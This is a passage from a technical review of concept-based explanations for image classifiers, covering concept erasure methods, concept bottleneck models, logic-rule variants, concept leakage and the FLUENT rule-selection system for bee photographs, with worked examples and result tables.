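For an invented example in two dimensions, let harbour = (1, 0), water = (0.6, 0.8) and z = (2, 1). Both concepts have a score of 2. Removing the harbour direction gives (0, 1), but this also lowers the water score to 0.8. Orthogonal erasure gives (0, 2.5), where harbour scores 0 and water still scores 2, but it moves the vector further from z to compensate for the overlap. The more the concepts overlap, the less the result may resemble anything the head received in training.

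SpLiCE, an earlier method, approximates z as a sum of a few concept vectors with positive weights, then erases concepts by removing their vectors from the sum. The sum omits anything in z that the concepts can't express, so the prediction can change even before a concept is erased. This happened so often with VGG19 that Canizales and colleagues stopped using SpLiCE on that network.

LEACE, another earlier method, uses training images to find a small change after which no linear classifier can detect the concept. That guarantee is stronger, but every new combination of concepts requires a new calculation.

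All three methods can disturb concepts they are meant to keep. If erasing "harbour" also weakens "water", a change in the label doesn't show which of the two mattered.

### Checking a set with one forward pass

A concept-based abductive explanation is a set of concepts that preserves the prediction no matter which of the other concepts are erased. With 300 concepts and a set of two, there are 2²⁹⁸ combinations to check. The researchers prove that testing the set once, with all the other concepts erased, is enough if the head is monotonic, meaning that restoring an erased concept never changes the prediction away from the original class. If the prediction stays the same in that test, it also stays the same as the other concepts are restored one at a time. A similar argument applies to contrastive sets.

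Canizales and colleagues tested this assumption by restoring up to ten random concepts to the most common sufficient sets. The label stayed the same in 99% of checks for VGG19 on satellite images, but in only 53% for rivers that ResNet18 had mistaken for crops. Most of the other results were between 65% and 88%. The researchers consider these results adequate support for the assumption in a probabilistic sense. At 53%, though, the set is sufficient only when all other concepts are erased, since restoring some of them changed the label in almost half the checks.

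They also prove that the simplified definition of a contrastive set is correct without monotonicity. But the search shrinks a set by trying to drop one concept at a time, so if the head isn't monotonic, the search can stop at a set of three concepts even though erasing just one of them would change the label.

### Three ways to search

The simplest algorithm goes through every set of one or two concepts, which is about 45,000 sets for a vocabulary of 300 concepts. It tests each set unless it contains a set the algorithm has already accepted.

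The second algorithm uses the link between the two kinds of set. It proposes a minimal set that hits every contrastive set found so far and doesn't contain a known sufficient set. If keeping only the proposed concepts preserves the label, the algorithm shrinks the proposal to a minimal sufficient set. Otherwise, the erased concepts must include a contrastive set, and it shrinks those instead. For the photograph of the ship, the search could go like this:

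| Concepts kept | Still "ship"? | New set |
|---|---|---|
| none | no | contrastive: {harbour, water} |
| harbour | yes | sufficient: {harbour} |
| water | no | contrastive: {harbour, mast} |
| mast, water | yes | sufficient: {mast, water} |

No other proposal is possible, so the search has found every set. With hundreds of concepts, it rarely finds them all, and the researchers stop it after 250 rounds.

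The third algorithm takes the sets that the second one found for any image in a group and tests them on all the other images. This finds explanations that the images share, but it also produces a great many of them. These are the average numbers per image with orthogonal erasure:

| Images | Sufficient sets, before and after sharing | Contrastive sets, before and after sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, correct (ResNet18) | 43, 548 | 8, 1,602 |
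| Trucks, misclassified (ResNet18) | 29, 88 | 7, 46 |
| Cats, correct (VGG19) | 63, 714 | 7, 337 |
| Lakes labelled "pasture" (VGG19) | 195, 10,234 | 52, 665 |

The second algorithm took 5 to 10 minutes for 700 images with orthogonal erasure or SpLiCE, which is less than a second per image. Testing all the small sets took up to two hours, and sharing sets between images took about five hours on average with orthogonal erasure. Runs with LEACE often reached the ten-hour limit, usually before the second algorithm had found any sufficient sets. The first algorithm also found almost none with LEACE, apparently because one or two concepts weren't enough.

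### A few sets for many images

Thousands of explanations per image are of little use to a reader, so Canizales and colleagues look for those that explain a whole group of images, such as all the correctly classified cars. They tested ResNet18, VGG19 and CLIP itself on RIVAL10 (photographs of ten kinds of animals and objects) and EuroSAT (satellite images of ten types of land).

For each of the four groups in the researchers' main results, five or fewer sets of concepts covered every image under at least one erasure method. Sets of one or two concepts tended to cover more images than larger sets. The researchers had first excluded every image that the vocabulary couldn't explain, for example because erasing all the concepts didn't change the label, so the coverage figures don't apply to all of a classifier's decisions.

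When each group was split at random, the most common sets in the two halves mostly overlapped far more than expected by chance. But both halves share the same concept vectors and linear maps, so any errors in these would recur in both. The same sets covered a much smaller share of the images when several groups were mixed together, so they seem to be characteristic of their group.

The choice of erasure method makes a large difference. These are the most common sets for cars that ResNet18 classified correctly:

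| Erasure method | Kind of set | Most common set | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | sufficient | flight (−) | 88% |
| Orthogonal | contrastive | drive, flight (−), animal (−), wild (−), hunter (−), farm (−) | 19% |
| SpLiCE | sufficient | wagon, continental, golf, civic | 17% |
| SpLiCE | contrastive | civic | 47% |
| LEACE | contrastive | wheel, barrier (−) | 89% |

With LEACE, erasing "civic" alone also changed the label for 88% of the cars. With orthogonal erasure, "flight (−)" was enough for the label in 88% of cases, even when everything else, including "civic", was erased. If the percentages refer to the same images, both results hold for at least 76% of them. A reader who sees only the LEACE result would conclude that the classifier needs "civic", but the orthogonal result alone would lead to the opposite conclusion.

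A similar conflict occurs within a single method. For satellite images of annual crops, orthogonal erasure of everything except "plate" kept ResNet18's label on 99% of the images. Erasing only "brown" changed the label on all of them, although the first test erases "brown" too. This would be impossible under monotonicity, because the concepts kept in the first test would have to overlap with those erased in the second. A reader therefore can't take "plate" as sufficient or "brown" as necessary in the ordinary sense for these images. One possible reason for the conflict is that erasing everything else also removes evidence for other classes.

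For deer, CLIP's most common sufficient and contrastive sets are more consistent with each other. The sufficient sets include {hunting}, {wildlife} and {rack, forest}, and the most common contrastive set contains all four of these words.

### Odd words and edited photographs

To judge whether the classifiers rely on sensible concepts, the researchers had the language model Gemini 3 Pro sort the vocabulary into relevant and irrelevant words for each group. An explanation counted as fully plausible if all its positive concepts were relevant and all its negative ones irrelevant. The explanations tended to be plausible, but many mixed relevant and irrelevant words. The set "boat, sausage, wreck, sea" was among the most common for ships in CLIP, and "fairy" and "coal" were each a common explanation for annual crops.

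Canizales and colleagues see such words as signs of spurious reasoning in the classifiers, but the words could equally come from the concept vectors. For VGG19, "milk" was sufficient for 57% of the cats. Cats and milk often occur together in text, so CLIP's vector for "milk" may point partly towards cats, in which case "milk" could be sufficient even for photographs that contain no milk. VGG19 had the least plausible explanations of the three networks, and the researchers suggest its poor linear maps may be the cause.

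Odd combinations of concepts can also be interpreted too generously. One explanation for ships was "bay, velvet (−)". The researchers suggest that "bay" can also mean a horse's colour, and that the negative "velvet" excludes this animal-related meaning. They don't test this, and among thousands of sets, some will fit a plausible interpretation by chance.

The most informative test is to edit the photographs themselves. The researchers took contrastive sets such as {sea, freight} for ships and {driver, parking} for cars, and used an image-editing model to remove these things from the pictures. In some of the ship pictures, they replaced the sea with dirt or grass. 96% of the edited images kept their original label, although the label had changed when the researchers erased the same concepts from the classifier's activations. If the classifier needed these things in the picture, the edits should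 have changed its label too.

Canizales and colleagues measured the concepts in the edited images and found that "sea" and the others were still positively present. They conclude that the encoder may infer concepts from context, so that a ship leads it to detect "sea" even on dry land. Alternatively, the vector for "sea" may partly represent ships, so that erasing it also removes evidence of the ship. In either case, a contrastive set from this method predicts the effect of editing the network's activations, but it does not reliably predict the effect of removing the named things from the image.

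## Classifiers built to decide through concepts and rules

Canizales and colleagues had to estimate which direction in a network's activations stood for "sea", and erasing that direction may also have removed part of the ship. A concept bottleneck model avoids this search. It learns from images with labelled concepts, has one output for each concept, and chooses the class from these outputs alone. A rule over the concepts can then be the model's actual last step instead of a description of the classifier. However, it remains uncertain whether an output labelled "sea" responds to the sea.

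### The bottleneck and how to train it

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older idea that ordinary neural networks had overtaken in accuracy. A network g turns an image x into concept scores, and a much smaller network f turns the scores into a label:

ŷ = f(g(x))

They tested it on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colours and beak shapes. Every photograph of a species got the same concept labels, decided by majority vote. If most crows have black wings, all crows are labelled black-winged, including those whose wings are out of view.

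The two networks can learn separately or together. In independent training, g learns to predict the concept labels, while f learns to predict the species from the true concept labels. In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's scores. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise

L_label(f(g(x)), y) + λ · L_concepts(g(x), c)

where y is the true species, c the true concepts, and λ sets how much the concepts count.

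| Training | f learns from | Wrong species | Wrong concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | true concepts | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | finished scores | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | scores that are still changing | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | – | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The last figure comes from linear detectors that Koh and colleagues trained on the ordinary network's activations, much as TCAV does. These detectors made about three times as many mistakes as the bottleneck models. In grading arthritis in knee x-rays, the bottleneck models used ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and were at least as accurate as the ordinary network.

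### Correcting a concept by hand

Because the label depends only on the concept scores, a person can change a score and see what happens to the label. Here is an invented example in which f computes

goldfinch = yellow breast + 2 × black cap
warbler = 2 × yellow breast − black cap

| | Yellow breast | Black cap | Goldfinch | Warbler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's scores | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
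| After correction | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 0.8 |

The model first predicts "warbler". A birder who can see the black cap sets the score for that feature to 1, without needing to know the species, and the prediction changes to "goldfinch".

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections using the labels in the datasets. For the x-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. For the birds, they corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, and had to correct several of these groups to make a large difference. The simulated expert never made a mistake, so a real expert's corrections would probably help less.

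Independently trained models benefited most from receiving the true concept values, because their f had learned from true values. An x-ray model whose joint training gave the concepts little weight got slightly worse when it received them, evidently because its concept scores had come to represent something other than the concepts.

### Reading a formula off the network

For birds, f computes a weighted sum of 112 scores for each species, which is hard to read as a reason. *Logic Explained Networks* (2021) named a family of networks that take concepts as input and give a logical formula for each class. *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021) describes a version that learns which few concepts matter.

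For each class, the network adds up the absolute weights attached to concept j, which gives a number γⱼ. It then makes the concepts compete for shares:

αⱼ = exp(γⱼ/τ) / Σₗ exp(γₗ/τ)

A smaller τ gives the concept with the highest γ a larger share. The network divides each share by the largest one and multiplies the concept's score by the result. If three concepts have γ values of 3, 2.8 and 1, and τ is 1, their shares are 0.51, 0.42 and 0.07, and the multipliers are 1, 0.82 and 0.14. Training also penalises the entropy of the shares, −Σ αⱼ log αⱼ, which is lowest when one concept has a share of 1.

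To get a formula, Barbiero and colleagues drop the concepts with multipliers below 0.5 and round the other scores to 0 or 1. They then list the combinations that occur, along with the network's answers. An invented table for goldfinches might be:

| Yellow breast | Black cap | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | goldfinch |
| 1 | 0 | other |
| 0 | 1 | other |

The rows with the answer "goldfinch" become the alternatives of a DNF formula. Here there is only one, "yellow breast ∧ black cap". With more rows, the method starts with those that cover the most images and adds others as long as they improve the formula's accuracy on validation images.

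The formula is still an approximation, because the third concept reaches the network at 14% of its strength and rounding loses information, as it does in NeSyFOLD.

On CUB, the network classified 93.0% of test images correctly, compared with 81.6% for a decision tree and 93.1% for a network without concepts. Koh and colleagues' ordinary network reached only 82.5% on the same dataset, so the set-ups must differ. The formulas' fidelity to the network was 99.86%, against 77.3% for an earlier network of this kind. If the 99.86% is an average over species, it is less impressive than it looks, because each species accounts for only about 0.5% of the photographs, so a formula that is never true would match the network about 99.5% of the time.

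The formulas also varied. Across five training runs, the concepts they used were only 36% consistent for birds, though they were 100% consistent for a simple task with handwritten digits. Each run produces a new network, so different formulas could each accurately describe their own network. But the variation is a reason not to treat any one formula as the definition of a species.

### Choosing from a book of rules

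In *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024) make the rules part of the classifier. Their model learns a small set of rules for each class. Each rule specifies whether each concept must be present, must be absent, or is ignored. For a new image, a neural network called the selector chooses a rule, and the model checks the rule against the concept scores.

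Suppose the rulebook for "bedroom" contains the two alternatives from the earlier example, and the image shows a living room with pillows, a lamp and a sofa. The scores are 0.1 for bed, 0.9 for wall, 0.9 for pillow, 0.8 for lamp and 0.7 for sofa.

| Rule | Selector's probability | Probability that the rule holds | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| bed ∧ wall | 0.2 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.02 |
| pillow ∧ lamp ∧ ¬sofa | 0.8 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.22 | 0.17 |

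The products add up to 0.19, so the answer is "not a bedroom". An ordinary DNF formula is true if any one of its alternatives is true, but here the selector must also pick that alternative. The model can therefore reject a photograph of a bed against a wall if the selector picks the other rule.

Since every decision goes through a rule in the book, one can prove things about all possible decisions before using the model. With these two rules, the model can never predict "bedroom" if it detects a sofa and no bed, because one rule requires a bed and the other excludes sofas. Debot and colleagues used this method to verify that a model trained on photographs of celebrities never predicts wavy hair for someone it classifies as bald. The proof covers only detected concepts, so the model may still predict wavy hair for a bald person if it fails to detect the baldness.

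When the task was to add two handwritten digits, for which the true rules are known, the model found all of them in every run. When the rulebook was too small to hold them all, the researchers added some correct rules halfway through training, and the model then corrected the rules it had learned. On the celebrity photographs, the model was 63.2% accurate, compared with 49.0% for a bottleneck with a linear last layer and 65.3% for a network without concepts.

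Some of this accuracy comes from the selector, which receives the image as well as the concepts. Debot and colleagues prove that the selector can produce any answer with just three rules: one that is always true, one that requires every concept to be present, and one that requires every concept to be absent. It can pick the first rule to answer "yes" and whichever of the others fails to answer "no", so the answer doesn't really depend on the concepts. To discourage this, training rewards rules that resemble the concepts in the images they apply to.

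The selector can contribute a lot to accuracy when concepts are missing. When Debot and colleagues removed the concepts for the digits 0 and 1, accuracy on sums fell only from 97.3% to 94.7%, while the accuracy of a bottleneck ending in a small neural network fell from 97.4% to 72.5%. They count this as a strength, and it does help accuracy. But the information about zeros and ones must have come through the selector's choice of rule, which no rule explains.

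### Gates between pairs of concepts

A linear last layer can't express "exactly one of A and B". Suppose it answers "yes" when

w_A·A + w_B·B + t > 0

where A and B are 0 or 1. With neither concept present the answer must be "no", so t ≤ 0. With only one present it must be "yes", so w_A + t > 0 and w_B + t > 0, which add up to w_A + w_B + 2t > 0. Since t isn't positive, w_A + w_B + t must be positive too. But that is the score when both concepts are present, and the answer there should be "no".

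Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues (2025), in *LogicCBMs*, put a layer of logic gates between the concepts and the linear layer. Each gate unit receives two concept scores, a and b, and calculates 16 logical operations on them in a "fuzzy" form that accepts values between 0 and 1. "Exactly one", also known as exclusive or, becomes

a + b − 2ab

For scores of 0 and 1 this gives the right answer in all four cases. Because it changes smoothly in between, training can adjust it like any other layer.

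The unit learns a weight for each operation and outputs the largest weighted result. Suppose "exactly one" has a weight of 0.7, "or" (a + b − ab) has 0.2, and the other 14 operations share the remaining 0.1:

| a | b | Exactly one | Weighted | Or | Weighted | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The output falls when both concepts are present, as it should. But in the second row the output comes from "or", even though "exactly one" has a much larger weight. A unit labeled "exactly one" may therefore apply another operation to some images, unless training puts nearly all the weight on one operation.

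| Accuracy | Birds (CUB) | Animals (AwA2) | 100 everyday classes (CIFAR100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogicCBM | 81.1% | 90.0% | 68.5% |
| Plain bottleneck | 75.2% | 88.8% | 55.4% |
| Bottleneck with a small neural network | 72.6% | 89.2% | 65.0% |
| Bottleneck with binary concepts | 63.6% | 83.0% | 47.4% |

LogicCBM made no errors on artificial pictures of spheres, cones and other solids, in which the classes follow known logical rules. It also found the right rule for each reported class.

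The rules for real photographs are harder to trust. One such rule is that a grasshopper sparrow has either a grey primary colour or an olive belly, but not both. Vemuri and colleagues paired the concepts at random because this worked as well as learning the pairs. Such a rule may therefore show only which logical operation was most useful for two randomly paired concepts.

It is also unclear how much of the gain is due to logic. With only eight simple operations, accuracy on birds dropped to 63.3%, well below the plain bottleneck. But these operations include passing a single concept through unchanged, so this model should be able to do almost everything a plain bottleneck does. Some of the drop therefore probably comes from the layer training poorly.

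They also trained the gates on CUB's true concept labels instead of photographs. Accuracy was 64% (an early Logic Explained Network reached 51%), compared with 81% from photographs. Estimated concepts shouldn't be more useful than true ones. Noise in the labels may explain part of the gap, but the estimated scores probably also contained information beyond the concepts themselves.

### Leakage

Researchers call this leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a model to recognise whether a handwritten digit is a 4 and whether it is a 5, using a dataset with no 4s or 5s. A second network then predicted from these two scores whether the digit was odd or even. Since the correct concept labels are always "no", its accuracy should have been no better than 50%, but it was 69%.

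A score works a bit like a measure of resemblance. Some digits look more like a 4 than others do, so a score of 0.03 instead of 0.01 gives some information about which digit it is. This leakage occurs even though the concept network learned before the odd-or-even task was introduced, so sequential training doesn't prevent it.

Joint training also encourages leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues made an artificial task in which the label depended on three independent concepts, but gave the model only two. A network given the true values of those two reached an AUC of 0.875 (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The bottleneck model reached 0.999 by encoding information about the missing concept in its scores for the other two. Adding an unlabelled output for the missing concept didn't solve the problem, because the model often used it for something else.

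Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish extra information about the label from extra information about other concepts. They describe a model that recommends cancer treatments using concepts from a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but no concept covers this, so the model may learn to encode it in the tumour grade score. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the encoded information about spread too. A rule that mentions the grade could look medically sensible and still depend on this hidden information.

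### Binary concepts

The obvious remedy for leakage is to round the scores, so that 0.03 and 0.01 both become 0. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts were unrelated to the labels. Accuracy was high with unrounded scores and fell to about 50% with binary ones, as it should. Parisini and colleagues consider leakage impossible if the concepts are binary and the two parts are trained independently.

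*Learning Concept-Driven Logical Rules for Interpretable and Generalizable Medical Image Classification* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Concept Rule Learner. The model combines binary concepts into rules through two layers of "and" and "or" units, then adds up the weights of the rules that apply. One of its rules for white blood cells associates lymphocytes with a round nucleus that fills most of the cell, which agrees with medical knowledge.

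| Accuracy | Skin disease | Skin disease, new dataset | White blood cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Rule Learner | 76.0% | 73.5% | 98.7% |
| Plain bottleneck | 76.4% | 62.4% | 98.9% |
| Binary concepts without rules | 73.5% | 63.8% | 98.2% |

The rules barely lowered accuracy on familiar data and raised it a lot on pictures from a dataset the model had not trained on. Gao and colleagues attribute this to rules that hold across datasets. Binary concepts can't be the main reason, because they helped only a little without rules. The advantage is smaller when measured by F1 score (63.4% against 57.5%), so part of it may come from favouring the more common diagnosis. The model's predictions of the skin concepts had an F1 score of only 52%, so a rule about ulcers often applies to skin without ulcers or fails to apply to skin with them.

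The same experiments suggest that binary concepts can leak too. The model without rules predicted only 64.5% of the blood cells' attributes correctly, but 98.2% of the cell types. It could hardly have been so accurate if it had used the attributes with their intended meanings, so it seems to have used the ones and zeros to encode the cell type in some other way.

### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

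Such a code is especially easy to learn on CUB, where each species has its own fixed list of concept labels. A network can recognise the species by any means, then output that species' list. Every concept will be correct and binary, even if none of them is based on the part of the bird it describes.

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) investigated how often this happens. CUB also has the labels an annotator originally gave each photograph. These agree with the species-level labels only about 82% of the time, partly because many features aren't visible in a given photograph. Bottleneck models match the species-level labels about 95% of the time, so they must be filling in what is typical of the species.

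The researchers then measured how well one can identify the species from concepts alone. With the annotators' labels for each photograph, the best of several classifiers reached 37.5%. They compared this with scores from models that had learned only the concepts, not the species. Some of these models calculated each score from a single small patch of the image:

| Source of the concept scores | Accuracy from scores | Accuracy from rounded scores |
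|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 72.1% | 72.6% |
| Patches 33 pixels wide | 42.8% | 46.0% |
| Patches 17 pixels wide | 32.0% | 31.8% |
| Patches 9 pixels wide | 15.9% | 12.6% |

When the model saw the whole image, rounding the concept scores hardly changed the accuracy, so binary concepts are no protection here. Limiting the model to patches 33 pixels wide brought the accuracy close to the 37.5% that the annotators' labels support. That figure isn't a strict limit, because the annotations are noisy, and small patches also make some concepts harder to recognise. Still, most of the species information in ordinary concept scores seems to come from outside the local evidence for each concept.

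Even with patches, the scores often depended on the wrong part of the bird. The strongest evidence for a concept was in the right place 80% of the time for head concepts but only 18% for body concepts, because the model judged body concepts from the head. Training on the labels for each photograph changed these figures to 59% and 46%. So a rule like "yellow breast ∧ black cap" could depend on the head alone.

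Concept embedding models, which represent each concept with a vector instead of one number, did worse in another test. Blurring the relevant part of the bird lowered the corresponding concept's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly more than blurring a random area did. But the blur changed the predicted species in 19% of cases, for a reason that a person watching the concept scores would have missed.

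Saralajew and colleagues object to crediting the concepts with accuracy that comes from elsewhere. They don't want to remove every leak, and they agree with the computer scientist Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga that a model with an incomplete list of concepts may need some extra information.

### Drawing the concepts from a trained model

Concepts that experts or language models choose in advance may not be the ones a network can use, which is one reason why information leaks around them. A method from researchers at MIT and the Polytechnic University of Milan takes the concepts from an existing classifier. MIT's *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* (2026) announced it in March 2026, and De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, describe how it works:

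1. A sparse autoencoder splits the trained classifier's activations into candidate concepts.
2. GPT-4.1 names each candidate after seeing ten images that activate it and ten that do not.
3. GPT-4.1 marks the presence or absence of each named concept in up to 1,000 images.
4. A new layer learns to predict these labels from the original network's activations, and a linear layer learns to predict the class from the concepts.

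The network stays unchanged up to the activations. The method produced 278 concepts for CUB and 2,648 for ImageNet, at a cost of about 16 cents each.

To limit leakage, De Santis and colleagues restrict how many concepts a decision can use. They multiply each concept's score by its weight for a class, ignore the sign, and count how many of the largest contributions it takes to reach 95% of the total. If the contributions are 5, 3, 1.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first three reach 9.5 out of 10, so the count is three. In the paper, five is the average count over images and classes, and the remaining 5% can come from any number of other concepts, although MIT describes five as a limit on the concepts used per prediction.

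| Accuracy with about five concepts | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| Converted model | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Concepts from a language model (LF-CBM) | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |

De Santis and colleagues tested whether the concepts' meanings matter by replacing the concepts with random words. An existing method, VLG-CBM, came close to the original classifier's accuracy on birds with one or two random words per prediction. VLG-CBM looks for each concept only in images of the classes that concept belongs to, so learning the concept is almost the same as learning the class. When they removed this shortcut, the method's accuracy dropped substantially.

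De Santis and colleagues found that, with their own method, real concepts clearly outperformed random words when a decision used three to five of them, but the advantage disappeared with ten or more. Limiting the number of concepts therefore reduces leakage, but they acknowledge that some remains, since even a few random words do much better than chance. They also point out that the step from image to concept is still a black box.

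### Which model the explanation describes

A converted model's explanations describe its own decisions, which may differ from the original model's. The two models share most of their network, but the converted model's concept layer was trained on GPT-4.1's labels and its last layer on the true classes. Unlike ERIC's rules, neither layer was trained on the original model's answers. Given their accuracies on birds, the two models could agree on anywhere from 50% to 97% of the photographs.

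As with NeSyFOLD's retrained networks, this matters mainly to someone who wants to understand the original model. *AnyBottle* (2026) comes somewhat closer to meeting that need. It takes a pool of concepts from a frozen network and trains a black-box classifier on the same network to act as a teacher. It then adds concepts to the bottleneck one at a time, concentrating on images where the bottleneck and the teacher disagree. The resulting model needs fewer concepts than comparable methods, and its answers stay close to the teacher's, although two models can give the same answers for different reasons.

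Some choices that improve a new classifier make it a worse explanation of an existing one. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) extracts concepts from CLIP and uses language models to filter out those that describe shortcuts, such as the background. This may produce a more sensible classifier, but a bottleneck whose vocabulary excludes backgrounds can't show an auditor whether an existing model relies on them.

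## Explaining bee photographs with rules written by experts or by language models

A concept bottleneck model learns from data how concepts lead to a class, but for many subjects experts have already written the rules down. Suppose an entomologist wants to explain to a novice why a photograph shows a green metallic sweat bee. The entomologist might first name the features that matter, then point to the green head and thorax and the pollen on the hind legs. The bee also lacks fuzzy body hair and dense hair on its hind legs. Missing features are harder to point to, and the novice may not know what a fuzzy bee looks like, so the entomologist shows pictures of other bees that have these features. Finally, the entomologist states the rule that a bee with a green head and thorax and pollen on its hind legs, but no fuzzy body and no dense hair on its hind legs, is a green metallic sweat bee.

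Mirhaji and colleagues designed FLUENT to automate this lesson. Experts still write the rules, but the system picks and illustrates one for each photograph.

### An earlier system for bees and wasps

The same group, Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, had already automated pointing out features in photographs in *HuTCH*, using one feature for bees (hair) and one for wasps (a "pinch-waist", the narrow connection between thorax and abdomen). They trained a convolutional network on photographs from the website iNaturalist, and trained a concept vector for each feature on 200 image regions that show it and 200 that don't. To highlight a feature, HuTCH cuts the picture into rectangles, runs each one through the network, and marks those whose activations best match the concept vector.

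Mirhaji and colleagues compared their highlights with the region an expert had marked in each of 120 photographs. The two best rectangles combined had an average intersection over union (IoU) of 0.31, compared with 0.19 for a heatmap of the classifier's gradients cut up in the same way. They conclude that their highlights are more teachable, although no learners took part.

The comparison doesn't show which method describes the classifier better. HuTCH looks for hair whenever the classifier labels a photograph "bee", whether or not hair influenced the label. The heatmap may have matched the expert less well because the network relied on something else, such as the wings.

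### How FLUENT chooses a rule

FLUENT starts from a pretrained network, the "backbone", which turns a photograph into a list of features. The researchers train a classifier on these features to predict the group of bee, and a separate linear predictor for each concept. The classifier doesn't receive the concept predictors' outputs. The rules for bees use four concepts:

| Group | Rule |
|---|---|
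| Bumble bee | fuzzy body ∧ ¬dense hind-leg hair |
| Hairy leg bee | fuzzy body ∧ dense hind-leg hair |
| Green metallic sweat bee | green head and thorax ∧ pollen on hind legs ∧ ¬fuzzy body ∧ ¬dense hind-leg hair |

A rule can also contain alternatives, as in (A ∨ B) ∧ ¬C. This is conjunctive normal form, a list of conditions that must all hold, each of which may consist of alternatives.

FLUENT assumes that exactly one rule is true of each image. The three rules for bees exclude each other, but they cover only 9 of the 16 possible combinations of the four concepts. A green bee without fuzz or pollen, for example, fits none of the rules. FLUENT would still assign it one, because it cannot detect such cases.

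Since the predictors make mistakes, FLUENT doesn't simply look up the rule that fits the predicted concepts. It first estimates from labelled images how often each predictor is wrong and how common each concept is. The score of rule r for image x is then

w(r, x) = Pr(predicted label | class of r) × Σ Π Pr(predicted cᵢ | true cᵢ) · Pr(true cᵢ)

The product is taken over the concepts that the rule mentions, and the sum over every combination of true values that would satisfy the rule. FLUENT divides each rule's score by the total for all rules to get its confidence, then selects the rule with the highest confidence.

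Here is an invented example with two rules, "green ∧ ¬fuzzy" for sweat bees and "fuzzy ∧ ¬green" for bumble bees:

| Concept | Share of bees with it | Predicted when present | Predicted when absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| green | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| fuzzy | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The classifier gives the label "sweat bee" to 95% of sweat bees and 5% of bumble bees. For one photograph it answers "sweat bee", but the concept predictors report both green and fuzzy, which fits neither rule. The sweat bee rule can only be true if the bee is green and the "fuzzy" prediction is wrong:

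0.95 × (0.9 × 0.3) × (0.3 × 0.4) = 0.95 × 0.0324 = 0.0308

The bumble bee rule requires the "green" prediction to be wrong instead:

0.05 × (0.8 × 0.6) × (0.1 × 0.7) = 0.05 × 0.0336 = 0.0017

The sweat bee rule therefore has the highest confidence, at 95%. The classifier's label determines this result, since the concepts alone would slightly favour the bumble bee (0.0336 against 0.0324).

The confidence also depends on how the experts write the rules. If the bumble bee rule were just "fuzzy", its score would be 0.05 × 0.48 = 0.024, and the confidence in the sweat bee rule would drop to 56%. The shorter rule scores higher because FLUENT leaves out predictions for concepts that a rule doesn't mention, in this case "green". If FLUENT scored both rules on both predictions, the confidence would be 79%. Mirhaji and colleagues derive this fuller calculation but don't use it in their experiments,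 and they acknowledge that their score can favour shorter rules.

To illustrate the selected rule, FLUENT blacks out one patch of the photograph at a time. For each concept that the rule requires, it highlights the patch that gives the lowest concept predictor score when covered. For each concept that must be absent, it finds the most similar reference picture that contains the concept and highlights the concept there. Jain and colleagues found that black patches can mislead a network. Also, because some patch always produces the lowest score, FLUENT highlights a patch even if the required concept isn't in the photograph.

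### Tests with 12 networks

Mirhaji and colleagues tested FLUENT with 12 backbones. They first used artificial images of 16 made-up patterns with names like "Alorn" and "Krad". There are three classes with two rules each, and each rule mentions eight patterns. One of the rules for the class "Kallow" is

(Alorn ∨ Vornex) ∧ (Frib ∨ Voop) ∧ ¬Krad ∧ ¬Zandool ∧ ¬Heffix ∧ ¬Sorbax

Because the researchers generated the images from the rules, they knew the correct rule for each one. The other test used 600 field photographs of bees. These are the results for five of the backbones, where "class of rule" shows how often the selected rule at least belonged to the correct class:

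| Backbone | Artificial: label | Concepts | Rule | Class of rule | Bees: label | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer (DINO) | 99.7% | 92.8% | 96.7% | 99.7% | 97.7% | 84.3% |
| Swin-B (larger training set) | 99.0% | 95.2% | 94.7% | 99.0% | 99.7% | 98.2% |
| ConvNeXt V2, fine-tuned with labels | 99.3% | 93.3% | 93.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 85.8% |
| ConvNeXt V2, not fine-tuned | 94.7% | 56.9% | 54.0% | 94.0% | 63.3% | 43.8% |
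| ResNet-50 (older version) | 39.0% | 79.9% | 69.7% | 85.3% | 91.2% | 87.8% |

On the artificial images, the best backbone led to the correct rule 96.7% of the time. ConvNeXt V2 without fine-tuning reached only 54.0%, although its labels were 94.7% accurate. Choosing at random between the two rules for the predicted class would give about 47%, so the concept predictors contributed very little. More training examples per concept generally helped. With the older ResNet-50, going from 100 to 500 examples of each kind raised rule accuracy from 35.3% to 69.7%.

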